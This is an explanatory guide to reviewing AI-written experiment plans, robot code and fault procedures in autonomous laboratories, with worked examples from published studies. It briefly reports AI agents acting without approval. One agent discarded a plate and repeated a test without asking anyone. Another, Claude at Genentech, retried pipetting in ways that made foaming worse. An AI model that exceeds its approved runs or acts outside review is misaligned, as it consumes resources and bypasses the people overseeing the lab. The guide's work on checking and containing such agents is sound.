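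The quickest check is to look up the line in the free register of known misidentified lines, which had 576 entries in June 2021 according to *Multiplex short tandem repeat profiling of immortalized hepatic stellate cell line*. This is worthwhile because researchers still use the WISH line as a model of the membrane around a fetus, although it consists of HeLa cervical cancer cells. But none of the misidentified or contaminated lines that NorthGene found were in the register. The mix-ups had probably happened in the customers' own laboratories, so only testing the cells would have revealed them.

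STR profiling has gaps too. It does not detect microbes or cells from another species, and it needs a reference profile. In 2025, 7% of the samples that NorthGene received for authentication had no public one. A wrong cell line usually ruins the experiment without hurting anyone, but it can become a safety problem if the cells carry a virus that the expected ones do not, because the laboratory will have chosen its precautions for the expected cells.

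### Matching the risk group to the containment level

After identifying the material, the reviewer still has to determine whether it may be used in that room and on that robot. Biosafety authorities sort organisms into four risk groups by how serious a disease they cause and whether treatment exists. The four laboratory containment levels usually correspond to these groups.

| Risk group | What the organisms can do | Usual containment |
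| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults, as with baker's yeast | Level 1: an open bench and basic hygiene |
| 2 | Cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable | Level 2: restricted access, and a safety cabinet for steps that could release droplets |
| 3 | Cause serious or fatal disease that may be treatable | Level 3: all open work in a cabinet, in a room that draws air inwards |
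| 4 | Cause serious or fatal disease that is usually untreatable | Level 4: sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

A procedure can require stricter containment than the risk group alone would suggest. Robots shake plates, spin tubes and squirt liquid out of pipette tips, and any of these can throw fine droplets into the air. The enclosure around a liquid handler often lacks the filter and controlled airflow of a safety cabinet. Even a safety cabinet may not contain droplets properly with a robot arm moving inside it, so someone has to test the airflow with the robot running.

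A small change in the plan can require a laboratory with a different biosafety level. US laboratories generally handle human cell lines at Biosafety Level 2, so if an AI switches from yeast to human cells, a laboratory approved only for Level 1 may no longer be suitable. In a cloud laboratory, the site that houses the robot must be cleared for the work, regardless of what the customer's own laboratory may handle. Some pathogens and toxins also require a government licence or registration, which the reviewer should see before anyone orders the material.

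### A fluorescent protein plasmid that differs from its map

Suppose an AI plans to find the temperature at which bacteria carrying the gene for green fluorescent protein glow most brightly. It will grow them in a 96-well plate, using K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The gene is on a plasmid, which the plan names and includes a sequence file for. The plasmid's map has 4,200 bases, but the file has 4,812. Software rotates the file's sequence to the same starting point as the map and reports three differences.

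| What the software reports | What it means | What the reviewer decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base 480 of the fluorescent protein gene differs, but the amino acid is the same | The bacteria make the same protein | Accept the difference and record it |
| Base 196 of the gene is C instead of T, which changes amino acid 66 from tyrosine to histidine | The protein glows blue instead of green | Send the plan back, because it sets the plate reader to measure green |
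| The file has 612 extra bases between two genes, with no close match in the databases | Unknown | Hold the run until somebody can explain them |

The blue protein is harmless, but the mistake could still waste a campaign. The plate reader would measure almost no green light in any well, and the AI might spend days trying to increase it with other temperatures or richer nutrients, even though the error was in the file.

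To explain the extra bases, the reviewer asks the scientist where the file came from and has the plasmid in the tube sequenced. If the plasmid matches the map, somebody attached the wrong file, and the reviewer can approve the plan once the right file is attached. If the plasmid contains the 612 bases and the scientist can show that a colleague designed them as a spacer with no working gene, the laboratory corrects the map, and the run can go ahead provided the colour is also right. If nobody can explain the bases, the run stays on hold and the question goes to the biosafety committee.

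The committee might not have seen the original plan, because the current NIH guidelines exempt most work with *E. coli* K-12, though an institution can set stricter rules. The exemption depends on knowing what the inserted DNA is, so it can't safely cover an unexplained sequence. The laboratory must also ask the committee before it inserts a gene for a toxin that harms people or animals, uses DNA from a Risk Group 3 or 4 organism, moves the plasmid into a strain that can cause disease, or grows more than 10 litres of culture. An AI could meet some of these conditions through a series of reasonable-looking changes. The approved range should therefore specify the strain, the exact plasmid sequence and the largest permitted culture.

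## Checking the executable code

The machines follow the executable code, not the plan that the reviewer approved. This code may be a script, a list of commands or a hardware file that only the robot's own software can open. Code can be valid, meaning that the machine accepts it and runs it to the end, but still carry out a different experiment from the one in the plan. For example, if the planned heating time is 30 minutes but the robot's delay command counts in seconds, `delay(30)` is valid but heats the plate for only 30 seconds.

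### Comparing the code with the plan

The most reliable method, though slow, is to match each step of the plan to the lines of code that carry it out, and then match each line of code to a step in the plan. The first pass reveals any step the code leaves out, and the second reveals anything the code adds, such as the caps that AutoDNA's agent put on its tubes.

| Compare | What to look for | Valid code that departs from the plan |
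| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | Minutes or seconds, milligrams or grams, microlitres or millilitres | A 30-minute wait lasts 30 seconds |
| Volumes | Amounts that allow for the concentration in the bottle | The robot adds 1 µL of a dilute solution instead of 100 µL |
| Positions | The source and destination of every transfer | The code takes "water" from the position where the acid stands |
| Order | Which material goes in first, and what happens before heating | The robot adds water to concentrated acid |
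| Heating and waiting | The temperature, the duration and the line that ends the heating | The plate reaches 40 degrees and stays there all weekend |
| Omitted steps | Capping, mixing, cooling and changing pipette tips | The robot heats open vials |
| Loops and branches | A maximum number of repeats, and an action for when the code reaches it | The code waits for a reading that a broken sensor will never give |

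Positions need particular care because the code identifies substances only by their position on the robot's deck. If an earlier line names a position "water", a command to draw from `water` draws from whatever bottle is there. The reviewer has to trace each name to its position, and somebody has to check that the right bottle is in that position on the deck.

Loops are easy to overlook because they are short. These three lines heat a plate until a coloured product appears:

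```
while absorbance < 1.0:
    heat(minutes=5)
    absorbance = read_plate()
```

A loop that heats a sample until its absorbance reaches 1.0 may never finish if the reaction or the plate reader's lamp fails, and the heating will continue until someone notices. The reviewer should ask for a maximum, such as 12 passes, after which the code turns off the heater and alerts a person. Retries need a maximum too. A robot that fails to pick up a tip can reasonably try again twice, but not indefinitely.

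Repetitive code is also quicker to read than its length suggests. A script that fills 96 wells may consist of one loop and a table of 96 volumes, so the reviewer can read the loop once and scan the table for odd values. Software can list every transfer and add up how much the code takes from each bottle. These totals can reveal errors that are not visible in any single line.

### A hundredfold dilution error

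The electrolyte recipe for AutoLabs contains a good example. The 500 µL vials need ethylene carbonate at six levels from 0% to 1.0%, but the robot has only a 1% stock solution of it in propylene carbonate, the main solvent. For a vial at 0.2%, the calculation has two steps:

0.2% × 500 µL = 1 µL of ethylene carbonate

1 µL ÷ 1% = 100 µL of stock

The remaining 400 µL is plain solvent. Panapitiya and colleagues found that models without reasoning, which answer without first working through the problem, stopped after the first step and treated the stock as pure ethylene carbonate. In simplified code, the two versions look like this:

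| | Correct | Faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the stock | `dispense("EC_stock_1pct", 100, "B1")` | `dispense("EC_stock_1pct", 1, "B1")` |
| Add the solvent | `dispense("PC", 400, "B1")` | `dispense("PC", 499, "B1")` |
| Ethylene carbonate in the vial | 1 µL, or 0.2% | 0.01 µL, or 0.002% |

The faulty version contains a hundredth of the intended amount, but it uses the right bottles and vial, has the steps in the right order, and fills the vial to exactly 500 µL. The number 1 also looks right to anyone who has just calculated that 0.2% of 500 is 1.

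Two quick checks would expose the error. The first is on the vials at the 1.0% level. The stock is itself 1% ethylene carbonate, so these vials must contain 500 µL of stock, and the code is wrong if it adds any plain solvent to them. The second is on the total volume of stock, which should be 6 mL for the 24 vials but is only 60 µL in the faulty code.

This mistake would not hurt anyone, but the vials would all contain almost no ethylene carbonate, and the researchers might conclude that it has no effect. The same confusion can be dangerous when a solution is stronger than the code assumes. If the code assumes 3% hydrogen peroxide and the bottle holds 30%, every vial gets ten times the intended dose. AutoLabs's agents made a related error in another test when they entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" into a calculation tool and so worked with the wrong concentration. For every solution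 in the code, the reviewer should compare the assumed concentration with the label on the bottle.

### How AutoLabs writes and checks its steps

In AutoLabs, a supervisor agent talks to the chemist and passes work to five others. They clarify the request, calculate the amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add operations such as heating and stirring, and write out the final steps. Another agent then checks the steps in one of two ways. In a guided check, it goes through seven topics, which are efficiency, units, delays, plates, solvents, transfers and the format of each addition. None of these topics covers caps or turning off the heat. In an unguided check, it looks for mistakes of any kind and may revise the steps up to five times.

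Panapitiya and colleagues tested the system on five requests of increasing difficulty:

- calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol;
- the 24 electrolytes;
- a reaction in aqueous ammonia, heated overnight;
- reactions between acids and alcohols, with samples moved to a second plate;
- a timed version of those reactions, stopped at six different points.

They compared 20 configurations, each with either a single agent or the whole team. Some used the non-reasoning model GPT-4o, others used the reasoning model o3-mini, and a few combined the two. The configurations also differed in their access to calculation tools and their type of self-check. Each configuration ran every test ten times, for a total of about 1,000 procedures. Nobody corrected the agents during these runs. If an agent asked a question, the software replied with an instruction to use its best judgement.

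One score measured the steps. Precision, P, is the share of the AI's steps that also appear in an expert's version, and recall, R, is the share of the expert's steps that the AI included. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect procedure scores 1, and the best configuration averaged about 0.87. The other score measured the quantities, using the root-mean-square error across the amounts of each chemical in each vial, divided by the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts. On this score, a perfect procedure gets 0, and the best configuration got about 0.03.

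Reasoning improved the amounts far more than the steps. Among single agents, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini cut the error in amounts by 75%, but raised the average step score only from 0.785 to 0.814. The models without reasoning often chose the right steps but got the amounts wrong, as with the ethylene carbonate.

A procedure can get a high step score despite a dangerous omission. The expert's electrolyte procedure has 11 steps. A version that leaves out only the capping step heats the salts in open vials, but it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/11, so it scores 0.95, well above the best average in the study. Leaving out a stirring step that hardly mattered would give the same score.

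Panapitiya and colleagues describe four errors that kept recurring:

- extra additions of solvent, which wasted time but did not make the result wrong;
- wrong volumes when a request involved a diluted stock or a percentage;
- missing operations, such as heating, stirring and capping;
- units that did not match the expert's.

The self-checks reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Unguided checks cut the error in amounts by 37% for the weakest configuration and by more than half for the rest, but they also added water unnecessarily. Guided checks improved the steps more than unguided checks did. A laboratory that relies on self-checks so has reason to use both kinds, and a reviewer who learns that an AI has checked its code should ask what it checked for.

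The wording of the request also made a large difference. The agents left out a wait in about 3% of cases or fewer when the request gave its length as a number, but in about 22% when it said only "overnight". Giving a number for every temperature, time and speed in the plan is an easy way to prevent such omissions.

### Fixed rules for the hardware file

AutoLabs's agents write short steps in a set format, and an ordinary program converts these into the file that drives the robot, following fixed rules. Panapitiya and colleagues chose this design because the files are long and language models can make mistakes in them even after several revisions. Every file they tried from the first four experiments loaded into the robot's software, but the fifth experiment caused occasional problems.

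A converter that follows fixed rules turns the same steps into the same commands every time, so an engineer can test it thoroughly once and the reviewer can then read 11 steps instead of a long hardware file. The converter does not correct errors in the steps. If they mistakenly call for 1 µL of stock, it will produce a command for 1 µL.

A language model also still supplies part of the file, including the chemical names it extracts and properties such as density and whether a substance is solid or liquid. A wrong density might not be visible in the steps, so the reviewer should ask for a list of these values and compare them with the safety data sheets. The agents' knowledge of the robot's limits comes from written instructions to the model, not from software that enforces them, and Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee compliance.

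### Results from newer systems

GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, from 2024 and early 2025, so the AutoLabs error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Newer studies suggest that whether code runs and whether it is correct are still separate problems. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) tested 13 systems on 294 tasks that involved turning a protocol into instrument code. General-purpose language models scored between 77 and 86 for quality, but fewer than 35% of their programs passed the checks on whether the code could run. ProtoPilot, the study's own specialised system, scored 95.5 and passed nearly all of those checks. A reviewer therefore needs to know which system wrote the code as well as which model it uses.

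*LabCompiler* (2026) scores whether code can run (executability) separately from whether code that runs still performs the intended experiment (fidelity). Its software first converts a protocol into a structured description, then writes code for a particular device. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this approach scored 33.9 points higher on executability and 28.3 points higher on fidelity than asking the same model for the code directly. Two language models scored fidelity, so they could have missed errors that language models tend to overlook.

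In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote scripts for an Opentrons liquid handler to join pieces of DNA. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the right DNA. The model's most frequent mistakes were wrong names for plates and wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and it consistently fixed these after seeing one error message. Reviewers should focus on mistakes that trigger no error message, such as a wrong volume that is within the robot's range, because these are more likely to remain when the code reaches them.

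Some omissions are invisible even in a line-by-line comparison, because the plan leaves the same thing out. *AEGIS* (2026) gives examples from common biological tests:

- The robot should take a fresh tip between a sample containing DNA and the control that must contain none.
- In a Bradford test, which measures protein, it should handle the reference solutions from weakest to strongest, so that any traces it carries over are small.
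- In a series of dilutions, it should mix after every one.

An experienced technician takes precautions such as changing pipette tips without being told. A robot that reuses a tip can carry DNA into the control and make a good experiment look contaminated. *AEGIS* reviews earlier tools for writing robot code and finds that none encodes rules for such precautions. A laboratory can write its own list of rules for the tests it runs most often and have software check the code against the list before a person reads the code.

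### What each automatic check can catch

Automatic checks are worth running before the human review because they are fast and fatigue does not affect them. They differ greatly in which errors they catch, and most would miss the dilution error.

| Check | Catches | Misses | The dilution error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schema check | Missing entries, wrong types, values outside the limits | Wrong values inside the limits | Passes |
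| Simulation | Wrong equipment names, impossible moves, overfilled wells | What the bottles really contain, and how liquids behave | Passes, unless somebody compares the totals |
| Dry run with water | Collisions, wrong positions, missed transfers, real timings | Reactions, fumes, thick liquids, powders | Visible if the stock position holds dyed water |
| Reviewed driver | Commands that no engineer has approved | Approved commands with the wrong amount or in the wrong order | Passes |
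| Device limits | Movements and settings beyond the machine's limits | Anything harmful within those limits | Passes |

A schema check like Ginkgo's can confirm that a volume is a number between 0 and 500, but it would accept either 1 or 100. Software can catch a wrong volume within that range by calculating the final contents of every vial from the code and comparing them with the plan. This calculation requires the concentration of each bottle, which a person should enter from the label. If the AI that wrote the code also supplies the concentrations, it may wrongly treat the stock as pure in both places, and the comparison won't detect the error.

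In a simulation, the robot's software runs the code without moving the robot. Panapitiya and colleagues simulated all five AutoLabs procedures, using versions corrected with an expert's help, before running the first two on the real robot. A simulator has to assume that each bottle holds what the code specifies. It may also use made-up sensor readings, so a loop that waits for an absorbance of 1.0 can end immediately in the simulation but never end in the laboratory. The reviewer should ask which readings were made up and have somebody test the loop with a reading that stays at zero.

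The laboratory should run the simulation itself and give the reviewer the log. The model in *ABC-Bench* had access to the vendor's simulator but did not always use it thoroughly. The study suggests that this is why the model's code did worse in the simulated tests than in the laboratory, where people kept returning the error messages to the model until the script ran.

A dry run uses the real machine with a harmless liquid in place of the reagents. It shows whether the arm hits a tall bottle, whether the caps come off, and how long the vials stay open. For the electrolytes, somebody could replace the stock with dyed water and the solvent with clear water. The vial at 0.2% would have a fifth of the dye's full colour in a correct run and look clear in the faulty one. Weighing the vials right after the stock addition would also reveal the fault, since 100 µL of water weighs 100 mg and 1 µL weighs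 1 mg. The finished vials would weigh the same in both versions because they all contain 500 µL.

Water is a poor substitute in a dry run for liquids that flow differently. *Model Hardware Standard*, an account by the technology consultancy noze of early laboratory tests with an AI agent, reports pipetting speeds from the biotechnology company Genentech. The agent settled on about 140 µL per second for water but only 10 µL per second for a protein solution. A dry run with water could therefore succeed at a speed about 14 times too high for the real sample. Water left in the tubing after a dry run of the electrolyte recipe could also be a hazard, because it could react with the hexafluorophosphate. Plain propylene carbonate would be a better test liquid for that recipe.

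### Drivers that the AI cannot rewrite

A driver is the software that turns a command such as "set temperature" into signals that one device understands. If an AI can change the driver, approving the commands offers little protection, because "set temperature to 40" could make the device do something else. In *PUDA*, engineers write and review the drivers, and the AI agent gets only a catalogue of finished commands. Each command does one defined thing, such as dispensing a given volume. The agent can choose commands and fill in the values, but it cannot rewrite the driver while an experiment is running.

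Before a command reaches a machine, PUDA checks that the command exists, that no required input is missing, and that each value has the right type and lies within the allowed range. An agent may help improve a driver between runs, but the new version enters the catalogue only after someone has reviewed and tested it and restarted the device's software.

This division saves the reviewer work, because an engineer can examine 20 commands once and every later protocol uses only those 20. It also makes errors in the catalogue more serious. PUDA builds the catalogue from the driver's code, including the descriptions that engineers write for each command. If a description gives the unit as microlitres but the command takes millilitres, every protocol written from that description will have volumes wrong by a factor of 1,000, unless the range check stops it.

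*PUDA* states that its software does not certify the chemistry or guarantee that every possible command is safe. It leaves those matters to range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval. A simulator is planned, so a laboratory that uses PUDA currently needs another way to rehearse a protocol.

### Device limits and the Carnegie Mellon test

Anthropic opened its Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. The standard gives every device a driver with simple commands to read or set a value. People who know the device describe it in ordinary language, either writing the description themselves or answering an agent's questions. The driver uses these descriptions to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an AI may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. According to *Holding the Light*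 (2026), an account by QuEra, a quantum computer company that tested the standard, the limits apply at the hardware interface and do not depend on the AI model.

Because the limit is independent of the model, a model that misreads its instructions still cannot exceed it. But the limit is correct only if the reference file describes the device correctly, so an engineer should compare the file with the manufacturer's manual. A limit that protects the device may also be unsafe for the experiment. For example, the liquid on a heater may boil at half the heater's maximum temperature.

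The main published evidence that the limits work comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, and then deliberately created six faults. noze lists them:

- a missing plate;
- a plate turned the wrong way round;
- a plate reader that was already busy;
- a disconnected camera;
- a device that did not respond;
- an active emergency stop.

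The system blocked all six before any device moved. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports the same result and identifies the agent's model as Claude Opus 4.8. Both reports appear to rest on the account that the project's partners published with the announcement, so they do not independently confirm the result. Neither gives the number of attempts for each fault. If there was one attempt each, a system that missed 30% of such faults would still have a 12% chance of blocking all six. noze found no public specification on 29 August, two days after the launch, which made it hard for outsiders to examine how the blocking worked.

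The result is believable, and the six faults are sensible ones to test, but they all concern whether the equipment is ready. None was a wrong volume, a missing step or a pair of incompatible chemicals, so the test provides no evidence that the standard would detect code that departs from the plan. The faulty electrolyte code would presumably have run if every plate had been in place and every device had responded.

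The Carnegie Mellon team wrote all its drivers and the software that coordinates them in about eight hours, while a vendor's version usually takes weeks. One driver operates a plate reader that people normally control by clicking on a screen. A driver like that may stop working or press the wrong button after the vendor changes the screen layout. When a laboratory can produce drivers this quickly, reviewing them may take longer than writing them, and the experiment's reviewer should ask who reviewed the drivers.

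### Fixed scripts and agents that decide live

With a fixed script, the reviewer reads the same code that will run. An agent that decides live chooses each command after seeing the latest result, so most of its commands don't exist when the reviewer approves the experiment. The reviewer can approve the agent's goal, permitted commands and limits, which means approving a range of possible command sequences.

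QuEra used both approaches on the same laser, which has to stay at a very exact frequency. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, experimented on the laser and wrote a program to restore that frequency after a disturbance. The finished program runs without the AI, and QuEra (2026) reports that engineers reviewed every step of the work. In 100 trials of each of seven kinds of disturbance, the program recovered the laser 695 times out of 700 and correctly reported failure in the other five.

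A fixed script can still be complex. This program reads the instruments, classifies any disturbance and selects a response, so it can do different things on different days. Eight successive yes-or-no decisions allow up to 256 routes through a script, so a reviewer who follows only the usual route checks a small part of what it can do. A practical way to check the rest, used in QuEra's test, is to cause each kind of fault on purpose, many times, and check the response. The results still apply the next day because the program has not changed, but they would be a weaker guide to a live agent, which may respond differently to the same fault.

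QuEra also let the AI tune the laser live. The AI evaluated settings about 12,500 times, and the system detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its frequency. No reviewer could have read those settings in advance, but advance review was unnecessary because bad settings did no lasting harm. Mistakes are harder to undo in most chemistry and biology experiments. For example, software cannot remove a reagent after it has been added to a vial.

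The tests at Genentech show how a live agent can make things worse by repeating commands that are each within device limits. The agent, Claude, was pipetting a protein solution, which foams easily. R&D World reports that it mistook errors caused by bubbles for software failures, and that its first response produced more foam. According to noze, it had retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further. People then told the agent to move to a clean well and mix less, and the team saved the lesson as a reusable instruction for later runs. A reviewer can read and approve that instruction, but had no chance to review the agent's first reaction.

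Letting an agent make decisions during a run has advantages. A script handles only the situations its author foresaw, and stopping a machine can ruin cells that have been growing for weeks. At Carnegie Mellon, the first run started at too high a concentration and gave unusable data. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the test without asking anyone. The decision was sensible, but the unplanned second run used more reagents and produced more waste. A reviewer who wants to allow such repeats should specify how many the agent may run.

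A middle course is for the agent to propose actions and for fixed software to accept or reject them. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, describes a demonstration in which somebody had left a plate or similar item in the wrong slot. The company's software requested a diagnosis and a recovery plan from Claude, then assessed the plan. The protection depends on how strict that assessment is. If it only tests whether the robot can make the moves, it has the same gap as a simulation. It is safer to give the software a short list of recovery actions that a person has already approved, such as returning a plate to its slot or pausing the run, and have it send anything else to the responsible reviewer.

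For work that could injure somebody, the laboratory should have the AI explore with harmless materials, write what it learned into a script, and submit the script for approval. Live control by the AI is easier to justify when the laboratory can undo every permitted action, or when even the worst permitted sequence of actions would do little harm.

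## Reviewing spill, fault and shutdown procedures

An experiment can end in an accident even when its code is correct, because robots drop vials, stirrers fail and networks go down. The reviewer therefore has to approve what the machines will do after a fault as well as during normal operation. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a standard American handbook, advises asking "What would happen if … ?" before starting any work, for example about a loss of electricity or water pressure. When no chemist is there to improvise a response, it has to be built into the equipment and code before the run starts.

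### Asking what could fail at each step

The reviewer can go through the plan one step at a time and ask five questions:

- What could leak, jam, overheat or lose power?
- How would the machines detect it?
- What would contain the spill, heat or gas?
- What would the machines do next?
- Whom would the system call?

The table applies these questions to three faults. The dropped vial comes from the electrolyte recipe. The stirrer is used in a reaction that gives off heat, where a pump slowly adds a reagent to a warm flask.

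| | Dropped vial | Failed stirrer during heating | Lost network link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What could go wrong | The salt meets moist air and releases hydrogen fluoride | Unreacted reagent builds up, then reacts all at once | A heater or pump carries on with its last command |
| Detection | A camera, or a scale under the rack | A sensor on the stirrer itself, or an unexpectedly low temperature | A device receives no signal for 30 seconds |
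| Containment | A tray with raised edges, inside a closed enclosure with an exhaust | A flask with spare room and a vent, behind a shield | The same barriers as for the step in progress |
| What the machines do next | The arm stops, the heater turns off and the exhaust keeps running | The pump and heater stop, cooling continues and the stirrer stays off | Each device goes to its safe state and discards old commands |
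| Whom the system calls | Someone nearby with training in hydrogen fluoride | The chemist responsible for the reaction | The engineer on call, by a route that avoids the failed link |

A single vial could release a dangerous amount of hydrogen fluoride. The fullest electrolyte vials each hold 50 mg of hexafluorophosphate, which could produce at most 33 mg of the gas. If all of it escaped into a one-cubic-metre enclosure, the concentration would be about 40 ppm, above the 30 ppm that NIOSH rates as immediately dangerous.

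Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia report that most laboratory robots have little perception or ability to handle errors on their own, and the laser scanners on mobile robots miss objects as small as a vial on the floor. In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted a mobile robot with cameras and gas sensors to address these limitations. One image model flags scenes that look abnormal, and a second identifies the problem. If the problem is unsafe, the robot stops, sends a picture to a person and waits for permission to continue.

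The researchers staged spills, broken glass and badly capped vials. When each was used alone, the first image model was right in 92% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, and the gas sensors were right in 88% to 90%. The cameras sometimes missed small transparent objects, and isopropanol vapour often stayed below the gas alarm's threshold. The combined system made no errors in 60 further runs, 30 of which contained a hazard. With only 30 hazards, the true miss rate could be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. Veeramani and colleagues say the models need more training before they are used for other tasks. The gas sensors were designed to detect organic vapours, so the electrolyte recipe would need a separate sensor for hydrogen fluoride.

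### Why restarting a stirrer can be dangerous

Restarting a stopped stirrer is an obvious repair but can be dangerous, and software that retries failed commands may do it within seconds. *What If Your Agitator Fails?* (2018), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an accident at a German factory in 1993. Workers were adding caustic soda to a 36-cubic-metre reactor at about 80 degrees. The reaction normally gave off so much heat that the reactor needed cooling, but this batch needed steam to keep it warm because the stirrer was off and the chemicals were collecting without mixing. When someone turned the stirrer on, the temperature rose above 160 degrees, a second reaction started, and a relief valve released 10 cubic metres of the contents over the surrounding area. Nobody was injured, but the direct costs were about 40 million Deutschmarks.

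The reviewer can estimate this danger in advance. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that when cooling fails, the temperature rises in proportion to the amount of unreacted material:

ΔT = u × ΔT_full

Here ΔT_full is the temperature rise if the whole reaction happened at once and no heat escaped, and u is the share of the reagent that is in the flask but has not reacted. Suppose ΔT_full is 120 degrees and the pump takes 30 minutes to add the reagent. If the stirrer fails and the pump runs for another 10 minutes, u could reach one third. Restarting the stirrer could then heat the flask by 40 degrees, from 60 to 100, which would boil ethanol violently.

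The pump should therefore stop as soon as the stirrer does, and the code should not restart the stirrer automatically. AIChE advises operators to get technical help before restarting it and to find out how long it was off, what went into the vessel during that time, and how the temperature and pressure changed. An autonomous laboratory can record these details and include them in the alert.

### Keeping control when the network fails

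A lost connection is dangerous if a device depends on a distant computer to tell it when to stop. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that ran a five-day chemistry campaign. The system received heartbeats, which are regular signals showing that the campaign program was still working. Separate software on the robot's own computer tracked the equipment's safety state and rejected commands that conflicted with that state. It also required a technician to certify the position of the vials before any chemistry began.

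Keeping these checks beside the robot is sensible, because local software can still act when the internet connection is down. But alerting only the AI to a missing heartbeat is not enough, since the AI may have no way to reach the heater. The heater's own controller should also turn the heat off if it stops receiving a regular signal.

Restoring the network connection can also cause problems. A delayed command to heat a plate may have made sense ten minutes earlier but not after someone has removed the lids. Commands should expire, and the run should resume only after a person has checked the equipment. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a section on failures of power and network connections, so a buyer can reasonably ask the manufacturer for its test results on both.

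### Emergency stops and safe states

An emergency stop mainly protects against moving machinery, and it can make a chemical hazard worse. On a Universal Robots arm, the emergency stop brings the arm to a controlled halt and then removes its drive power, which may leave it holding an open vial above a hotplate. If the same button cuts power to the whole bench, it may also stop stirring, cooling and ventilation. Alfaisal University's *Electrical safety* warns that a power loss can stop fume hoods and let vapours into the room, and that chemicals in a failed refrigerator can give off flammable or toxic vapour as they warm.

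Some machines have a stop that keeps the power on, such as Universal Robots' safeguard stop, which a light curtain or scanner can trigger to halt the arm. According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an ordinary machine stop may keep power on where a circuit needs it, but an emergency stop may not. The laboratory therefore needs both kinds of stop, and the reviewer should ask which equipment each button turns off. The exhaust and cooling can often have a separate power supply.

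NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, which covers an earlier version of the European rules, provides useful criteria for checking an emergency stop. The stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards, and must trigger protective movements where necessary. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

A safe state is specific to a step, so one shutdown routine will rarely suit a whole run. For the electrolyte recipe, the reviewer might approve these:

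| Step | What a complete power cut could do | Safe state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensing the salts | Stop the dry gas while powder sits in open vials | Dry gas and exhaust on, bottles closed, vials capped if the capper still works |
| Adding the solvent | Leave the arm holding a full pipette tip | Tip emptied into a dry waste vial, arm still, dry gas and exhaust on |
| Heating and stirring | Turn off the exhaust as well as the heater | Heater off, caps on, exhaust on |
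| Waiting for collection | Let gas collect behind the door | Plate at 25 degrees, exhaust on, door shut |

The plan should also state how long each safe state lasts. An exhaust with a two-hour battery cannot keep an enclosure safe for a weekend. Some steps have no good stopping point, such as just after a reagent is added, before the cooling has caught up. At those steps, the plan should have the robot finish a short sequence before stopping, unless someone is in its way.

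Before the first real run, the laboratory should cause faults on purpose, with plain propylene carbonate in the vials. Someone should press the emergency stop during each step, unplug the stirrer, pull out the network cable and switch off the mains supply. The reviewer needs a record of what each device did and how long it took. A simulation cannot replace this test because it will miss problems in how the equipment is installed, such as the exhaust and the robot sharing a fuse.

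### Running with nobody in the room

Universities have long had rules for experiments that run overnight, and most of these rules suit robots well. The National Research Council would rather avoid unattended work, but makes researchers responsible for designing it so that losing electricity, cooling water or inert gas does not release anything hazardous. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* recommends automatic protection against overheating, the smallest practical amounts of hazardous material, and an inspection of the equipment by an experienced colleague. The Colorado School of Mines' *Unattended Processes* requires a supervisor to approve an unattended process and sign the notice posted beside it. Approval before leaving a hazardous experiment is therefore an established practice, and Tobias and Wahab's proposal extends it to machine-written plans and code.

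The common rule that someone should stay with an unfamiliar procedure fits autonomous laboratories badly. The University of Minnesota's *Unattended Operations* tells researchers to stay if they have never run the reaction before or if it cannot fail safely. Caltech likewise says nobody should leave a procedure during its first scale-up. An AI campaign may consist almost entirely of reactions that nobody has run before, so a strict reading would require a person to watch every one.

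A reasonable compromise is to apply the rule to the approved range. People watch the first few runs, including the most demanding run the range allows, and the laboratory operates unattended only if those go well. Somebody has to stay again for a new reaction, a larger vessel or a different heating method. The Minnesota guidance also includes a rule that the temperature should be constant for at least an hour before anyone leaves. The electrolytes are hot for only 30 minutes, so a laboratory that followed the one-hour rule for each plate would never leave the robot alone. For short runs, stable results over several plates are a better sign that people can leave.

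The notice on the door also needs to change. Minnesota asks for it to show the date, duration, temperature, hazards, shutdown procedure and a contact. In a campaign, some of these details may change every hour, so a screen can show the current run. A printed sheet should also list the worst hazards in the approved range, because firefighters may arrive when the power is off.

### Chemist Eye and the risk of fire

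*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a camera system for a University of Liverpool laboratory where people work alongside three mobile robots. Some of its stations have a colour camera, a depth sensor and loudspeakers. Others have an infrared camera that measures temperatures from 20 to 400 degrees at a chosen spot, such as a hotplate. A vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, checks whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone seems to have collapsed.

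If someone is not wearing a lab coat, the system stops the robots and plays a spoken warning. It messages other staff if the person still has no coat on after ten minutes. It does not check for goggles or gloves. For a suspected collapse or fire, it alerts staff and prompts the model for the robots' destination.

The researchers tested two small models, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3, on recordings from the laboratory. On simple pictures, the better model was right about lab coats 97.5% of the time and about posture 97.0%. Results were worse on 900 harder pictures of up to three people, some partly hidden. The last two rows of the table come from separate simulated emergencies, in which the models chose positions for the robots on a map.

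| What the model had to get right | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-Phi3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who seems to have collapsed | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Person who has not collapsed | 75.0% | 83.0% |
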